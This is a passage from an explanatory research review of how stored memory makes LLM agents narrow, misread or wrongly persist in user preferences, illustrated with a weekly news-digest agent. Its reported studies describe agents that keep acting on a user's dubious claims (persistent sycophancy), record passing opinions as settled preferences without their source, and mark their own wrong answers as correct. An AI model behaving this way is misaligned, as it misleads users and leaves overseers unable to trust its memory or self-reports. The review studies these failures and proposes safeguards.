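| Average of 13 models | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |

Both kinds of information lowered recall in all 13 models, and the profile always lowered it more. This matters for a digest agent because a stored preference is more like a line in a profile than like a retrieved conversation.

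The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Wang and colleagues also fitted a regression to 800 results and found that a profile lowered recall by 0.055 and retrieved conversations lowered it by 0.025. If recall runs from 0 to 1 there, as in the definition, these are drops of 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points, compared with 38 and 26 in the table. The profile explained 7.5% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared), and the retrieved conversations explained 1.7%.

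In a further check that varied the number of retrieved passages, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 62.5% of the useful options when it had both kinds of information. That is about twice the 30.6% in the main results for what seems to be the same setting. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so operators can't reliably use these figures to predict how much a particular agent will leave out.

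Asking five models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the information about the user improved their useful-item recall only a little. Recall rose by 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points, and no model got above 53%, although all of them had reached at least 71% without user information. Claude Haiku 4.5 largely stopped making irrelevant remarks about the user, and its score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91 out of 100, but its recall rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%.

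So a model can stop mentioning a preference and still use it to choose what to include. For example, a digest agent might leave out parking without ever writing "since you don't follow parking." An auditor therefore can't rely on the wording of the drafts to tell which preferences the agent is using.

### Narrowing that the user may want

Both research groups tried to rule out the possibility that a drop in variety just means personalization works. Someone who loves Pat Metheny may be glad to hear about him again, and a shorter list of advice may be better than a long one.

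Tan and colleagues kept the category of a preference but changed the situation. For example, if a user prefers Python for small cloud programs, the question might ask which programming language to use for something quite different. The questions were impersonal and did not ask for a recommendation that suits the user. This makes the Metheny case convincing, because the user's taste has no bearing on who should represent a country. Other cases are less clear, and Tan and colleagues accept that people may disagree about whether a preference applies. When two people independently judged which preferences were suitable for the test, they agreed 81% of the time.

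Some narrowing is legitimate, so Wang and colleagues counted only lost options that would have been useful to the particular user. A language model judged which options were useful, and six people agreed with its judgments 84% of the time on average. The omissions also followed stereotypes. When asked about ways to earn extra income, models steered users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and women towards selling crafts, and they mentioned consulting less often to people in poor health. These users are unlikely to have wanted their options selected this way.

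Still, users don't always need high recall, and some might prefer five well-chosen suggestions to all 16 useful ones. People rated the answers' usefulness at 4.6 out of 5 without user information and 4.3 with both kinds, even though recall had halved. Perhaps the missing options didn't matter much, or perhaps the raters didn't notice the gaps because they had never seen those options. An operator who surveyed the analyst's satisfaction would face the same uncertainty, because the analyst hasn't seen the missing options either.

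These safeguards make the two benchmarks more convincing but less like a digest. The analyst wants the agent to select items, so a preference about parking is relevant, and the difficulty is whether the agent has understood it correctly. MemBubble comes closer to what happens when the agent applies a rule too broadly, as when "Leave out parking" leads it to omit a court ruling on accessibility.

Another difference is that MemBubble's preferences are for something, while a cut is against something. A liking for Metheny can draw all ten answers to one musician, but "Leave out parking" removes only one of 30 subjects. If a digest were spread evenly over 30 subjects, its class entropy would be log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits, and removing parking would lower it by 1%, to 4.86 bits. The agent would have to drop 15 subjects to lose a whole bit. A single cut is therefore unlikely to narrow a digest as abruptly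 as a liking narrowed the answers in MemBubble, unless the agent applies the cut far too widely. How much the digest narrows depends largely on how cuts accumulate and what the agent puts in place of the missing subjects.

### Popularity bias without a crowd

The digest agent's language model tends to give certain answers, and other models often give the same ones, even though the agent has no data from many users about what is popular.

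In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open questions, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's model Qwen wrote exactly the same sentence.

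Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that two answers to the same question typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. Some of the effect remains, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

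The critics also confirmed that models can produce one idea far more often than others. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river, as did 90.2% of the answers from the original study. The remaining answers contained many rarer ideas. But the models may not be more predictable than people, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody has collected a matching set of human answers.

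Favourites like these could take the place of the crowd's preferences when an agent fills a gap in the digest. The agent might replace parking with electric cars simply because they are the model's usual example of transport news. Agents built on different models might make the same choice, so switching models might not help. This is an inference, because both studies looked at answers that models generated, while a digest agent selects from a pool.

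Memory can also counter popularity bias. In the Metheny case, the model favoured Yo-Yo Ma, but with memory of the user it named someone the user liked instead. Its answers became both narrower and less generic. A stored liking for dial-a-ride buses could likewise keep an agent from replacing them with electric cars. An agent that learns only from cuts stores many dislikes and no likes, so its memory cannot counter popularity bias this way.

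Schaeffer and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt can make models give their most common idea less often. For example, when they told models to consider what most models would say and then choose something else, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a language model could assign to a single idea. But the number of different ideas did not increase significantly, so such an instruction may stop electric cars from dominating the digest without bringing back the less obvious subjects.

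### When several people edit

A crowd also returns if the analyst shares the digest with colleagues who edit it too. Suppose five people take turns editing. Four don't want rail freight and cut 90% of its items, while the fifth wants it and cuts 30%. If the agent ignores who made each cut, it records a rate of

(4 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 5 = 78%.

Rail freight looks like an unwanted subject, so the agent would drop it for everyone, including the person who needs it. That would be popularity bias in a small group, because the majority's preferences would determine what the minority sees.

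Studies have found that shared memory can lose or disturb individual preferences. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) gave five synthetic users different wishes for the documents that agents wrote, such as the date format and the order of sections. The users stated these wishes only in the first of three rounds. With one memory for everyone, the agents solved more tasks, but their later documents followed only 11% of the wishes, the same as with no memory. The writer of this shared memory was not given personal material, and giving it that material raised the figure only to 15%. The agents followed up to 90% of the wishes with a system that decided whether each memory entry should apply to one user, one agent, one combination of the two, or everyone.

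Labelling preferences with their owner doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents look up other users' preferences as hints, labelled with their owner. On tasks such as arranging deliveries and travel, all four models tested had lower average success than when they shared only methods and kept each user's preferences separate. The differences on these tasks were small, between 0.2 and 3.2 percentage points, but they reached 7.6 points on coding tasks. Neither study measured variety or checked whether the majority's preferences overrode other users' preferences.

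Only one of these experiments used real edits, and it was very small. In *Context-Mediated Domain Adaptation in Multi-Agent Sensemaking Systems* (Wolter, Haag and colleagues, 2026), five experts on how people read charts edited research questions that a language model had written about three papers. The experts worked one after another. After each set of edits, the system inferred general lessons and used them to write questions for the next paper and the next expert.

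The experts contributed 6, 16, 20, 3 and 1 of the 46 extracted lessons, so two people supplied 78% of the shared memory. The people who edited most had the most influence, even though they were a minority, and the person who came last worked with questions shaped almost entirely by others. In a shared digest, a colleague who edits heavily could similarly determine what a busier colleague sees.

Some of the lessons rested on very little evidence. When one expert deleted the word "granularity", the system inferred a preference for more concise and direct language. It stored this as knowledge about the field, although the deletion may have reflected one person's taste or applied only to that sentence. But when an expert added low-vision users to a question, the system drew a lesson about accessibility that could broaden the questions for everyone who came later. Pooling experts' additions may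 therefore widen what an agent offers, even if pooling their cuts narrows it.

The first expert rated the unedited questions 2.9 out of 5 on average, the fourth 4.1 and the fifth 3.6. The last two experts also edited very little. Without a control group, it is unclear whether the system improved or these experts were more generous or less inclined to edit. Wolter and colleagues did not measure whether the questions became more alike. They leave separating expert corrections from personal preferences and resolving contradictory lessons to future work.

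### The experiment nobody has published

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have let a user's cuts accumulate over many runs and measured whether the agent's selection narrows. MemBubble uses fixed histories, so the model's answers never lead to new reactions, which Tan and colleagues list as a limitation. PRISK doesn't update its memories either. Both benchmarks therefore measure a single pass from memory to answer and leave out the feedback loop in which answers also change memory.

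Studies that do follow an agent over time have not measured whether it comes to offer less. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), people worked with an agent over three sessions, and memory increasingly improved how well it remembered their preferences and how satisfied they were. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) gave an agent feedback over 12 tasks, and its average score on the later ones was 0.78, compared with 0.52 for an agent without memory or feedback. Both results show that accumulated memory can be useful, but an agent that satisfied its user by dropping everything risky could have produced similar results.

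The existing results don't settle whether narrowing would grow or fade as an agent gathers experience. In MemBubble, longer histories generally led to less narrowing, but the added conversations were unrelated to the preference and did not depend on anything the agent had done. Each Monday, by contrast, the user makes more edits about the same task, and only on subjects the agent chose to surface.

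## How a misread preference is carried forward

A misread preference can return even after someone deletes it, because the agent may infer it again from drafts that the mistake has shaped.

### One misread cut over four Mondays

Suppose transport policy is one of the digest's 30 subjects, and the analyst wants it covered. One Monday the draft includes news of a council vote on bus lanes, which the analyst already sent to colleagues on Friday.

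1. The analyst cuts the item because it is a duplicate. The agent saves the note "No policy news."
2. The next Monday, the agent reads the note and leaves out a national consultation on fares. The analyst hasn't heard of the consultation, so they trim two other items and send the digest out. No edit contradicts the note, so the agent saves it again, as CIPHER would.
3. On the third Monday, the agent updates its summary of the analyst's tastes from the latest edited digests. These cover timetables, software and vehicles but not policy, so the agent writes "Prefers practical news about services and technology."
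4. Before the fourth run, a developer finds "No policy news" and deletes it. The agent still has the summary, so it skips policy again. It also skips a story about bus fares because a council committee set them.

When the agent wrote the summary, it treated its own omissions as evidence about the analyst. The Bayesian example shows how misleading this can be. If each subject comes up every third Monday and the analyst keeps 70% of wanted items and 10% of unwanted ones, a wanted subject is missing from the edited digest on 77% of Mondays and an unwanted one on 97%. An agent that didn't account for its own rule would multiply the odds that policy is unwanted by 0.967/0.767, or 1.26, for every Monday without policy news. After 13 such Mondays, the probability that policy is unwanted would rise from 0.25, its value after the first cut, to 0.87. It should stay at 0.25, because the rule keeps policy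 out whether or not the analyst wants it, which makes the correct multiplier 1.

### Rules that agents infer again

When a faulty rule influences what an agent does, the record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent can derive a new rule with the same fault from that record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and distinguishes it from error propagation, in which the agent retrieves the old rule again. Deleting the old rule stops the propagation but doesn't remove the records or any rules already derived from them.

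Wang and colleagues tested whether agents do better without stored rules, using three open-weight models and three sets of text-based tasks: household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agents attempted 50 training tasks and updated their memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks. The table gives the success rate after the tenth round, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set.

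| What the agent kept in memory | Success |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts, with guidance rebuilt for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Records and inferred rules | 49.3% |
| Inferred rules | 49.0% |

The researchers call the first design Anti-Persistence. Before each task, the agent retrieves records of a few similar past attempts. Depending on what has worked on similar tasks, it either uses these records unchanged or turns them into guidance, such as a list of mistakes to avoid. After the task, it discards any guidance and keeps only a record of the new attempt and its outcome.

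The four designs differ in several ways, so a narrower comparison is more informative. Wang and colleagues let agents write guidance as before and varied only whether they stored it for later tasks. Discarding the guidance raised success rates in all four settings. The gains were 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points with Qwen3-Coder-Next, and 12.3 and 28.0 points with Llama-4-Scout, the weaker model on these tasks.

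Storing rules did harm, though perhaps not by reproducing errors. The researchers flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. This is only an association. For example, hard tasks could lead agents both to retrieve the same rules and to fail. The results also don't include the number of rules in each group.

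The tasks also had right answers, and the agent found out whether it had succeeded, for example in putting a hot egg on the dining table. A digest agent would have to judge its success by what the analyst kept and cut, and both depend on what the agent chose to show. The experiment therefore supports the claim that stored rules can be worse than the records behind them more strongly than it supports any claim about taste.

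Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 vetted each new rule for the shopping tasks, the success rate of the agent that stored only rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when the researchers added the vetted rules to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

### How much the loop can add

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, model how far such a loop raises the share of wrong entries in memory. Let p be that share, e₀ the agent's error rate with a clean memory, and κ the strength with which wrong entries cause new errors. The error rate is then e₀ + κp. In the simplest case, the agent trusts everything it writes and new entries gradually replace old ones, so the share of wrong entries settles where it equals the error rate:

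p = e₀ + κp, so p = e₀/(1 − κ)

Asadolahi and colleagues measured a κ of about 0.38 in an agent that writes database queries. If the digest agent had the same κ and misread one cut in five when its memory was clean, about 32% of its rules would eventually be wrong instead of 20%. Nobody has measured κ for a digest agent, and it could be higher because each wrong exclusion hides the evidence against it.

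Agents that grade their own work do better than this simplest case, but not well enough to stop the loop. When models graded their own answers to factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

### What happens when an agent rewrites its memory

The agent in the example also rewrote its summary from week to week, and repeated rewriting can damage a memory even when all the evidence is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 pattern puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. When the model updated its lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles by the tenth round, but when it wrote the lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one after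 50 rounds.

The problem also occurs with stronger models. Zhang and colleagues also gave coding agents full control over their own memory. With GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so memory still helped, but less than at its peak.

The researchers identify three causes. Models grouped cases that didn't belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted their lessons too closely to a narrow range of examples. Dropping a condition could turn "Leave out policy news the analyst has already seen" into "Leave out policy news". A digest agent is likely to see a narrow range of examples, since it works on one task and its own rules limit which cases come up.

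In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims through an agent's memory as the agent rewrote it after every action. At one point the memory recorded that the agent was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, even though it repeatedly saw that the pot was empty. Later the location became wrong again, and the claim about the pot grew vague and then disappeared without the agent ever correcting it.

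Choi and colleagues selected this run after the fact, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. It does show that an auditor shouldn't take a rule's disappearance as proof that the agent has learned the rule was wrong. If "No policy news" disappears from a summary, the agent may have forgotten the rule without gaining any reason to cover policy, and it could easily infer the rule again.

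### Errors that no longer show

A clean-looking draft is weak evidence too. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in the third turn of simulated 15-turn conversations and traced it over the remaining 12 turns. They ran each conversation in four versions. In the first, the error entered only the assistant's memory. In the second, it could influence only what the simulated user asked next. The third allowed both effects, and the fourth allowed neither.

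In the next turn, the error raised the share of answers containing the false statement by 58 percentage points with one small model and 64 with another. By the twelfth turn, the increase had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. But the false statement stayed in memory longer than it showed up in ordinary answers, and direct questions could still elicit it. An auditor could test the digest agent the same way, by asking whether it would include a particular policy story instead of waiting for one to be missing.

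Errors generally lasted longer when they entered through memory than through the user's questions. Xiao and colleagues compared six kinds of information, including plans, routines and facts about the user. False preferences lasted longest with Qwen2.5-7B, while false plans lasted longest with OLMo3-7B.

A memory that the model kept rewriting gradually lost the error, while one that stored each exchange as a separate entry retained it. The separate entries kept the error because the false statement was part of the exchange. Raw records of edits do not have this problem. An edit log correctly records that the analyst cut an item on a certain date, and the mistake is in the agent's interpretation of that cut. A developer can therefore keep every edit and still discard the interpretations.

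The researchers also tried to repair the damage a few turns after the error. The table shows how much less often direct questions brought out the false statement after the repair.

| What the researchers restored | Reduction in remaining error |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 27.5% |
| The memory | 70.2% |
| Both | 98.3% |

In the digest, past drafts play a similar role to the conversation. A developer who deletes "No policy news" but lets the agent keep learning from drafts it wrote under that rule has fixed only part of the problem. The figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers could copy a clean memory from a version of the conversation without the error. An operator has such a copy only if they saved one before the mistake.

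### Correcting the note or telling the agent

The analyst might notice the missing policy news and tell the agent, "I do want policy news." Whether this works depends partly on whether the agent changes the note.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem they call persistent sycophancy, in which an agent saves a user's dubious claim and relies on it in later conversations. They tested 16 models in two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In one of their 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right. In a new session, where the agent has only its notes from the first conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalogue and keep everything.

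Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same task. The newest models relied on the claims less often, in 40.8% of runs with a saved note and 16.8% of runs without one.

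Agents also made claims sound more certain when saving them. In 38.8% of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled preference. In 25.0%, the agent left out that the claim came from the user. A digest agent makes a similar change when it records "The analyst doesn't want policy news" instead of "The analyst cut one policy item on 2 March."

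Mao and colleagues then tried three ways of correcting the agent between the two sessions, using one model, MiniMax-M3. The table gives the percentage of failures in follow-up questions on the same topic.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| User takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
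| User tells the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

Asking for a change to the note worked about twice as well as taking back the claim, but roughly three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two such requests. The analyst should therefore check the memory, or the product should let the analyst edit it directly.

Strongly instructing the agent before the first conversation not to save the claim worked about as well. This reduced failures from 35.3% to 29.3% in Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% in OpenClaw. The researchers didn't measure how many useful preferences the agents lost by following this instruction or by treating all notes as unverified.

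### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

*MemSyco-Bench* gives an idea of that loss. Instructing DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate improved its results when a remembered preference conflicted with evidence. The gain was 31.6 points when the model had the full conversation history. But on tasks where the model should have used a preference, the same instruction lowered its accuracy by 13 to 21 points. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points depending on the memory system. A digest agent that treated everything in its memory as unreliable might similarly bring back policy news along with all the subjects the analyst really doesn't want.

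In one of the benchmark's tasks on scope, the agent must follow the detailed requirements for a team report even though the user prefers concise writing. With the full conversation history, Qwen3-8B got 70% of the scope tasks right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79%. With Mem0, the figures fell to 13% and 28%.

Little of the drop with Mem0 came from the models applying preferences too widely. The share of answers that wrongly followed the preference rose only from 25% to 27% with Qwen and from 17% to 21% with DeepSeek. Most of the new errors were of other kinds, perhaps because Mem0's short facts omitted details the task needed. With another system, SuperMemory, Qwen wrongly followed the preference in 57% of cases, but DeepSeek did so in only 19%.

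With Qwen and three of the memory systems, 61% to 62% of all errors on the benchmark came after the system had found the relevant memory. A developer should therefore test whether a rule explicitly limited to the digest still affects the analyst's board papers.

### What to store, and what it costs

The agent should keep the raw edit log, including a list of the items it left out of the draft. Without that list, nobody can tell whether a Monday digest lacks policy news because there was none or because the agent excluded it. The log for a weekly digest is small. A draft of ten 100-token items, an edited version with seven and a 15-token headline for each of 30 candidates come to 2,150 tokens a week, or about 112,000 a year. That would fit into the 256,000-token context of Qwen3-Coder-Next, but an agent that runs every hour would outgrow it within weeks. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't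 see raw records as a permanent substitute for summaries. In their experiments, agents that were free to choose mostly kept the raw records and solved about twice as many puzzles as agents that had to summarize.

The agent could rebuild its inferred rules from the log in one pass every month instead of patching last week's summary. It should count only reactions to items it surfaced, or it will infer "No policy news" again from its own omissions. The model would have to reread the log, and the rules may change between rebuilds for no good reason, which makes them harder for the analyst to review. Rebuilding doesn't necessarily take more model calls overall. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 10.2 for the agent that stored only rules, although using the records without any guidance took fewer calls in five of the nine settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge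 that discarding guidance also discards reliable knowledge. The agent should keep any rule that the analyst has confirmed in words, because that rule isn't an inference.

An agent should record where each rule came from and which drafts it influenced, because correcting the original mistake isn't enough. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent facts about fictional suppliers, some of them wrong, and let it store conclusions based on those facts. When they corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the agent answered 90.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion. The longer they waited to correct a fact, the more conclusions the agent had built on it.

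The agent needs to record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion, not everything it consulted. Chae and colleagues had a language model select these facts. In the longest chains of reasoning, the recorded links led to about half of the conclusions connected to a corrected fact, but to 95% to 100% of those that were wrong. The same number of randomly chosen links led to only about two-thirds of the wrong ones. In runs where the agent repaired its memory as it went, using the selective links meant reworking 44% to 57% fewer conclusions than following every connection, with almost the same accuracy.

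The agent should record enough evidence to support its conclusion. Suppose it needs two cuts before it writes a rule, and the analyst has made three. No single cut is necessary, because the other two would still support the rule, so an agent that recorded only necessary cuts would record none. It should record at least two. Tracing will probably be less reliable in a digest than for the supplier conclusions, because those followed from fixed logical rules, while cuts only make a preference more or less likely.

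For each draft, the log could contain an entry such as "Left out the fares consultation because of 'No policy news'." When the developer deletes that rule, the agent can find the summary it based on the affected drafts and reconsider it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, recommends recording which memories an agent retrieved, where they originally came from, whether they were still valid and what they influenced. Such entries add text to every run and work only if the agent gives the real reason. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that recording what each stored verdict was based on was nearly as safe as checking everything and took 37% fewer checks, but only to the extent that the agent had written the reasons down.

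Correcting the store itself requires someone to find the wrong rule, change it and check that no copy or reworded version survives. That takes attention, which the agent was supposed to save. Deleting the rule also destroys the record of the mistake. *PACMI* (2026), a method for invalidating outdated memories, keeps the original text and marks it as superseded. It also labels entries that depend on that text "needs verification" and lowers their priority. In the digest, "No policy news" would be marked as superseded, and the agent would give the summary about practical news less weight until someone had checked it.

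Asadolahi and colleagues found that a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first, so it may not be a reliable substitute for the analyst in that check. In Claude Haiku 4.5's memory of factual answers, the correlation between the stored grades and the truth was 0.22. It rose to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the entries, and to 0.81 when the grader looked up outside evidence. A second model might detect from the log that the bus lane story was old by Monday, but only the analyst can confirm that they cut it for that reason.

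## When the user's preferences change

An agent can interpret every cut correctly and still end up with wrong rules, because the analyst's preferences may change after the agent records them. *STALE* (2026), a study of whether agents notice that their memories are out of date, points out that users may never announce such a change, so the agent has to infer it from indirect evidence. For a digest agent, that evidence is mostly cuts, and quite different changes in preference can lead to the same cuts.

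### Three explanations for the same cuts

Suppose the analyst kept nearly every story about cycle lanes until December, then cut three in a row on 5 January, 26 January and 16 February. The agent now has a rule, "Leave out cycle lanes." There are at least three possible explanations:

- The analyst's wants have changed. Another team has taken over cycling, and the analyst no longer needs the news.
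- The analyst's situation has changed for a while. The authority has to settle its budget by 31 March, and until then the analyst only has time for news about costs.
- The analyst has adapted to the drafts. In autumn the agent noted a liking for stories about public opposition, and since then it has written up every cycle lane as a row over lost parking spaces. The analyst has come to think of the subject as a string of local quarrels.

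The rule is right only if another team has taken over cycling. If the budget is the reason, the rule should end in March, and if the drafts are the reason, the agent should change how it writes about cycle lanes. The cuts are identical, but later evidence could tell the cases apart:

| Later evidence | Wants changed | Situation changed | Adapted to the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to cycle-lane items in April | Cuts them | Keeps them | Cuts them |
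| Reaction in April to an item from a memory-off run, without the slant | Cuts it | Keeps it | May well keep it |
| What happened shortly before the first cut | New duties | A deadline or event | A change in the drafts |

The analyst can only react to items about cycle lanes if the agent shows them again. With the probabilities from the Bayesian example, the probability that the analyst keeps two in a row would be 0.49 if they want the subject and 0.01 if they don't, so two trials would usually be enough to recognize a temporary change.

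Clinicians seem to often cut details from notes for temporary reasons. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often shortened, moved or removed details of a patient's social circumstances, such as transport needs, which can affect care. They may have done so because the details were secondary at that visit and would have made the note too long. An agent that learned from these edits to stop recording transport needs would leave them out of the note for the next patient who can't get to the clinic.

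*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from more than a million social media reactions, separates lasting preferences from short-term intents, such as an interest in a travel destination that ends with the trip. It accepts a lasting preference only with a support score of at least 20 from explicit reactions, such as likes, or 50 from implicit ones, such as lingering on a post. A short-term intent needs a score of only 3. These thresholds are meant for users with thousands of reactions a month. If each cut counted as one point and the analyst cut an unwanted subject every three weeks, it would take about 14 months to reach 20. By this standard, almost everything a weekly agent infers from cuts is a short-term intent, and the agent should store it as one.

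Benchmarks rarely include users who adapt to the agent. *EvoArena* (2026) generates preferences that change up to five times because of new experiences, constraints, routines or contexts, or because they were temporary. It does not list the agent's own earlier output as a cause of change.

### PAHF: questions before, corrections after

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes PAHF, an agent framework that gets feedback at two points. Before acting, the agent searches its memory, and if the request is ambiguous and it finds no relevant note, it asks the user. After acting, it accepts corrections and rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one. In the paper's example, the agent asks a user named Kate what she likes to drink and notes that it is Coke. The next day it brings her Coke, but she explains that she prefers tea when she is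 sleepy, as she is now. On the third day it brings tea, but Kate now wants coffee, so she corrects it again.

They tested the agent with simulated users in two settings. In one, it fetched or put away objects in homes and offices for 40 users. In the other, it chose products for 20 users, or bought nothing if no product was suitable. The test had four phases:

1. The agent starts with an empty memory and learns from feedback.
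2. It does new tasks for the same users without feedback.
3. The researchers give each user a new set of preferences, and the agent learns from feedback again, starting with its old memory.
4. It does new tasks for the changed users without feedback.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent got right in the two phases without feedback.

| Agent | Objects, before the change | Objects, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
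|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

Learning from corrections alone is slow at first because the agent has to get something wrong before it can learn. For each preference the agent doesn't know, the user gets a wrong drink and has to explain the mistake. The agents that asked questions did much better from the first round, although the agent that learned only from corrections had nearly caught up by the time of the tests.

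An agent that relies only on questions fails after a change because it asks only when it notices a gap in its memory. Once it has noted that Kate likes Coke, a request for her favourite drink no longer seems ambiguous. In the third phase this agent rarely asked questions, even though it was often wrong, and with objects it ended up worse than an agent without memory. In shopping it stayed well ahead of the agent without memory, perhaps because each purchase depends on several features and its notes left more gaps to ask about.

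PAHF scored 70.5% with objects before the preferences changed and 68.8% after, but it may have recovered less completely than these scores suggest. The agent without memory improved from 32.3% to 44.8%, so the tasks were probably easier after the change. PAHF's lead over that agent shrank from 38 to 24 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues also analyse the two kinds of feedback mathematically. Suppose preferences change K times in T rounds, a share γ of the rounds is ambiguous, and in each of those the agent asks k questions that each have m equally informative answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most proportional to

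K + γT·m^(−k).

The first term allows one mistake per change, after which the user corrects the agent. The second covers ambiguous requests. Two questions with three possible answers each, for example, reduce the chance of a mistake to at most 1/9.

The first term depends on the user noticing the mistake. Kate can see that she has the wrong drink, but if the analyst becomes interested in a subject that the agent excludes, the draft contains nothing for the analyst to correct. The digest agent is then in the same position as the agent that only asked questions, because its rule already covers the subject and it has no uncertainty to ask about. A developer should therefore not use the agent's uncertainty as the only trigger for asking.

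### HabitusMem: beliefs with a status

When a user's preference changes, an agent needs to stop using the old preference as well as save the new one. In *TEPA* (2026), an agent whose memory only added entries succeeded in about 14% of cases after preferences had completely reversed, far less often than an agent with no memory. The outdated preference was still about the right topic, so the agent kept retrieving it. TEPA's own method, which tests new preferences and revokes old ones, did about as well as no memory.

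*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores beliefs about the user instead of fragments of what the user said. A small language model trained for this task reads the raw history and the current request and writes a list of records. Each record contains a claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status (active, superseded or retracted). For the digest, a record might read "Cycle lanes are low priority; cuts on 5 January, 26 January and 16 February; until the budget is settled; active." The model writes new records from the history whenever the history or the request changes, so it doesn't build on its own earlier summaries.

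Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with agents based on Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On 5,000 multiple-choice questions that required knowledge of a user, the agents got 53.7% and 48.4% right with HabitusMem, 4.8 and 4.6 percentage points more than with the best of five other compact memory systems. With the full history, they got 57% and about 52% right. But when they had to write answers themselves, they scored higher with HabitusMem than with the full history. In a set of ordering and booking tasks, they succeeded in all four attempts at only about 13% of tasks with HabitusMem, compared with 13% and 11% with the full history.

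Little of the gain seems to come from keeping track of changes. Compared with a plain list, the fields for evidence, scope and status added only 1.3 and 1.9 points on the multiple-choice questions. Training the writing model without examples of updates changed the results by about one point at most, and slightly improved them with Qwen. Tailoring the records to the request mattered much more. Without it, accuracy fell to 40% and 34%. A digest agent would probably benefit less from tailoring, because its request hardly changes from week to week.

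The questions may also be a poor test of recent changes. The writing model read only the beginning of each history. With Qwen, giving it mostly recent messages instead lowered accuracy by about three points. A digest agent that ignored recent edits would miss the analyst's move to another team.

A smaller test with ten topics did examine changes directly. When a new preference had replaced an old one, both agents answered correctly in nine of ten cases. When the user had withdrawn a preference without replacing it, the records included the withdrawal in all ten cases, but one agent respected it in only one case and the other in only two. It may therefore be safer to keep a withdrawn rule such as "Leave out cycle lanes" in the log but remove it from the prompt than to show it to the agent labelled as no longer applying.

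### Remembered but not used

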